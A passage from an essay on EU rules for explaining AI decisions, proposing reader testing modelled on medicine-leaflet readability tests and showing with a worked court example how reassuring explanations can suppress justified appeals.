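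Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires explanations to be tested on readers. Ankolekar (2026), writing about patients, notes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what makes an explanation meaningful. The Court has filled part of that gap for the GDPR. Ankolekar also questions whether a human intermediary solves the problem. In a study of mammogram reading, wrong AI suggestions biased radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis regardless of their experience, so a doctor's explanation may only pass on the AI's conclusion. Patients may still not understand a doctor's explanation even when it is good, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulties with tasks such as finding and understanding health information.

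### A pass mark for medicine leaflets

The EU already requires evidence from readers for the leaflets in medicine packets. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a leaflet must reflect the results of consultations with the patients it is meant for, to ensure that it is legible, clear and easy to use. The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes the usual way to carry out these consultations.

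The company first tries its questions on a few people, then interviews two groups of ten. The guideline suggests about 12 to 15 questions on the most important points, such as how much to take and what to do about a side effect. Participants keep the leaflet during the test. They have to find the relevant passage and explain it in their own words. At least 90% must find the information, and at least 90% of those must show that they understand it:

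required success rate = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

With 20 people, this means about 16 must both find and understand the answer. The leaflet must meet this standard on each question, so a good average can't make up for a dangerous misunderstanding about the dose. The guideline also advises companies to include people who don't normally work with written documents, and it allows other testing methods.

Twenty people is a small sample. If only 70% of all readers could answer a question, the leaflet would still have about a 24% chance of reaching 16 out of 20 on it. A leaflet this weak on every question would almost certainly fail at least one, but a single serious weakness could go undetected. The two rounds are partly meant to find and fix such problems, which a small test does well. The result is less convincing as proof that nearly everyone understands the leaflet.

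A bank could adapt the method by giving refused applicants their letter and asking what limit they exceeded, what they would have to change and how to appeal. Whoever writes these questions strongly influences whether the letter passes. If the bank bases them on its own vague letter, it might ask whether it considered the applicant's income. Nearly everyone would find the answer, so the letter would pass. The letter would fail only if someone asked for the limit, which it doesn't contain. The questions should therefore be based on what applicants need to do, and a regulator or consumer group could write them before seeing the letter.

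A pass would also show only that people understood the text. Medicine regulators check separately that a leaflet is accurate, and AI explanations would need an equivalent check for faithfulness. Thousands of patients read the same leaflet for years, but a language model can write a new explanation for each applicant, so the bank couldn't test every letter. It could instead test a random sample or restrict the model to a template that has already passed testing with readers.

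### Accepting a decision without understanding it

Ratings can show whether the people who receive an explanation accept the decision, which may be enough for someone who thinks explanations are supposed to make decisions acceptable. Acceptance matters, especially for courts, which depend on people's willingness to follow their rulings. But it can rise for reasons unrelated to comprehension. In a study of 859 UK adults, explanations raised trust in AI-assisted court decisions and lowered people's intention to appeal.

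The explanations may have helped people see that a decision was right, saving them a pointless appeal, or they may have merely sounded authoritative and discouraged people who had been wronged. Trust and intentions to appeal can't distinguish these possibilities, because either could reduce the total number of appeals.

Suppose a court makes 100 decisions with the help of AI, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, 30% of the people in each group appeal. The court then tries a reassuring explanation and an informative one.

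| Explanation | Appeals against right decisions | Appeals against wrong decisions | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 30 |
| Reassuring | 12 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 15 |
| Informative | 8 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 20 |

Both explanations reduce appeals, but the reassuring one reduces them more, so the court would choose it if it judged explanations by how many people accept its decisions. However, the reassuring explanation halves the number of wrong decisions that people challenge, while the informative one doubles it. The informative explanation also leads to the fewest pointless appeals.

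To make this comparison, the court has to know which decisions were wrong. It can't learn this from appeals alone, because people who were wrongly reassured don't file them. It could have a second judge review a random sample of all decisions without seeing the AI's recommendation or explanation, then check whether the people in the wrongly decided cases had appealed.
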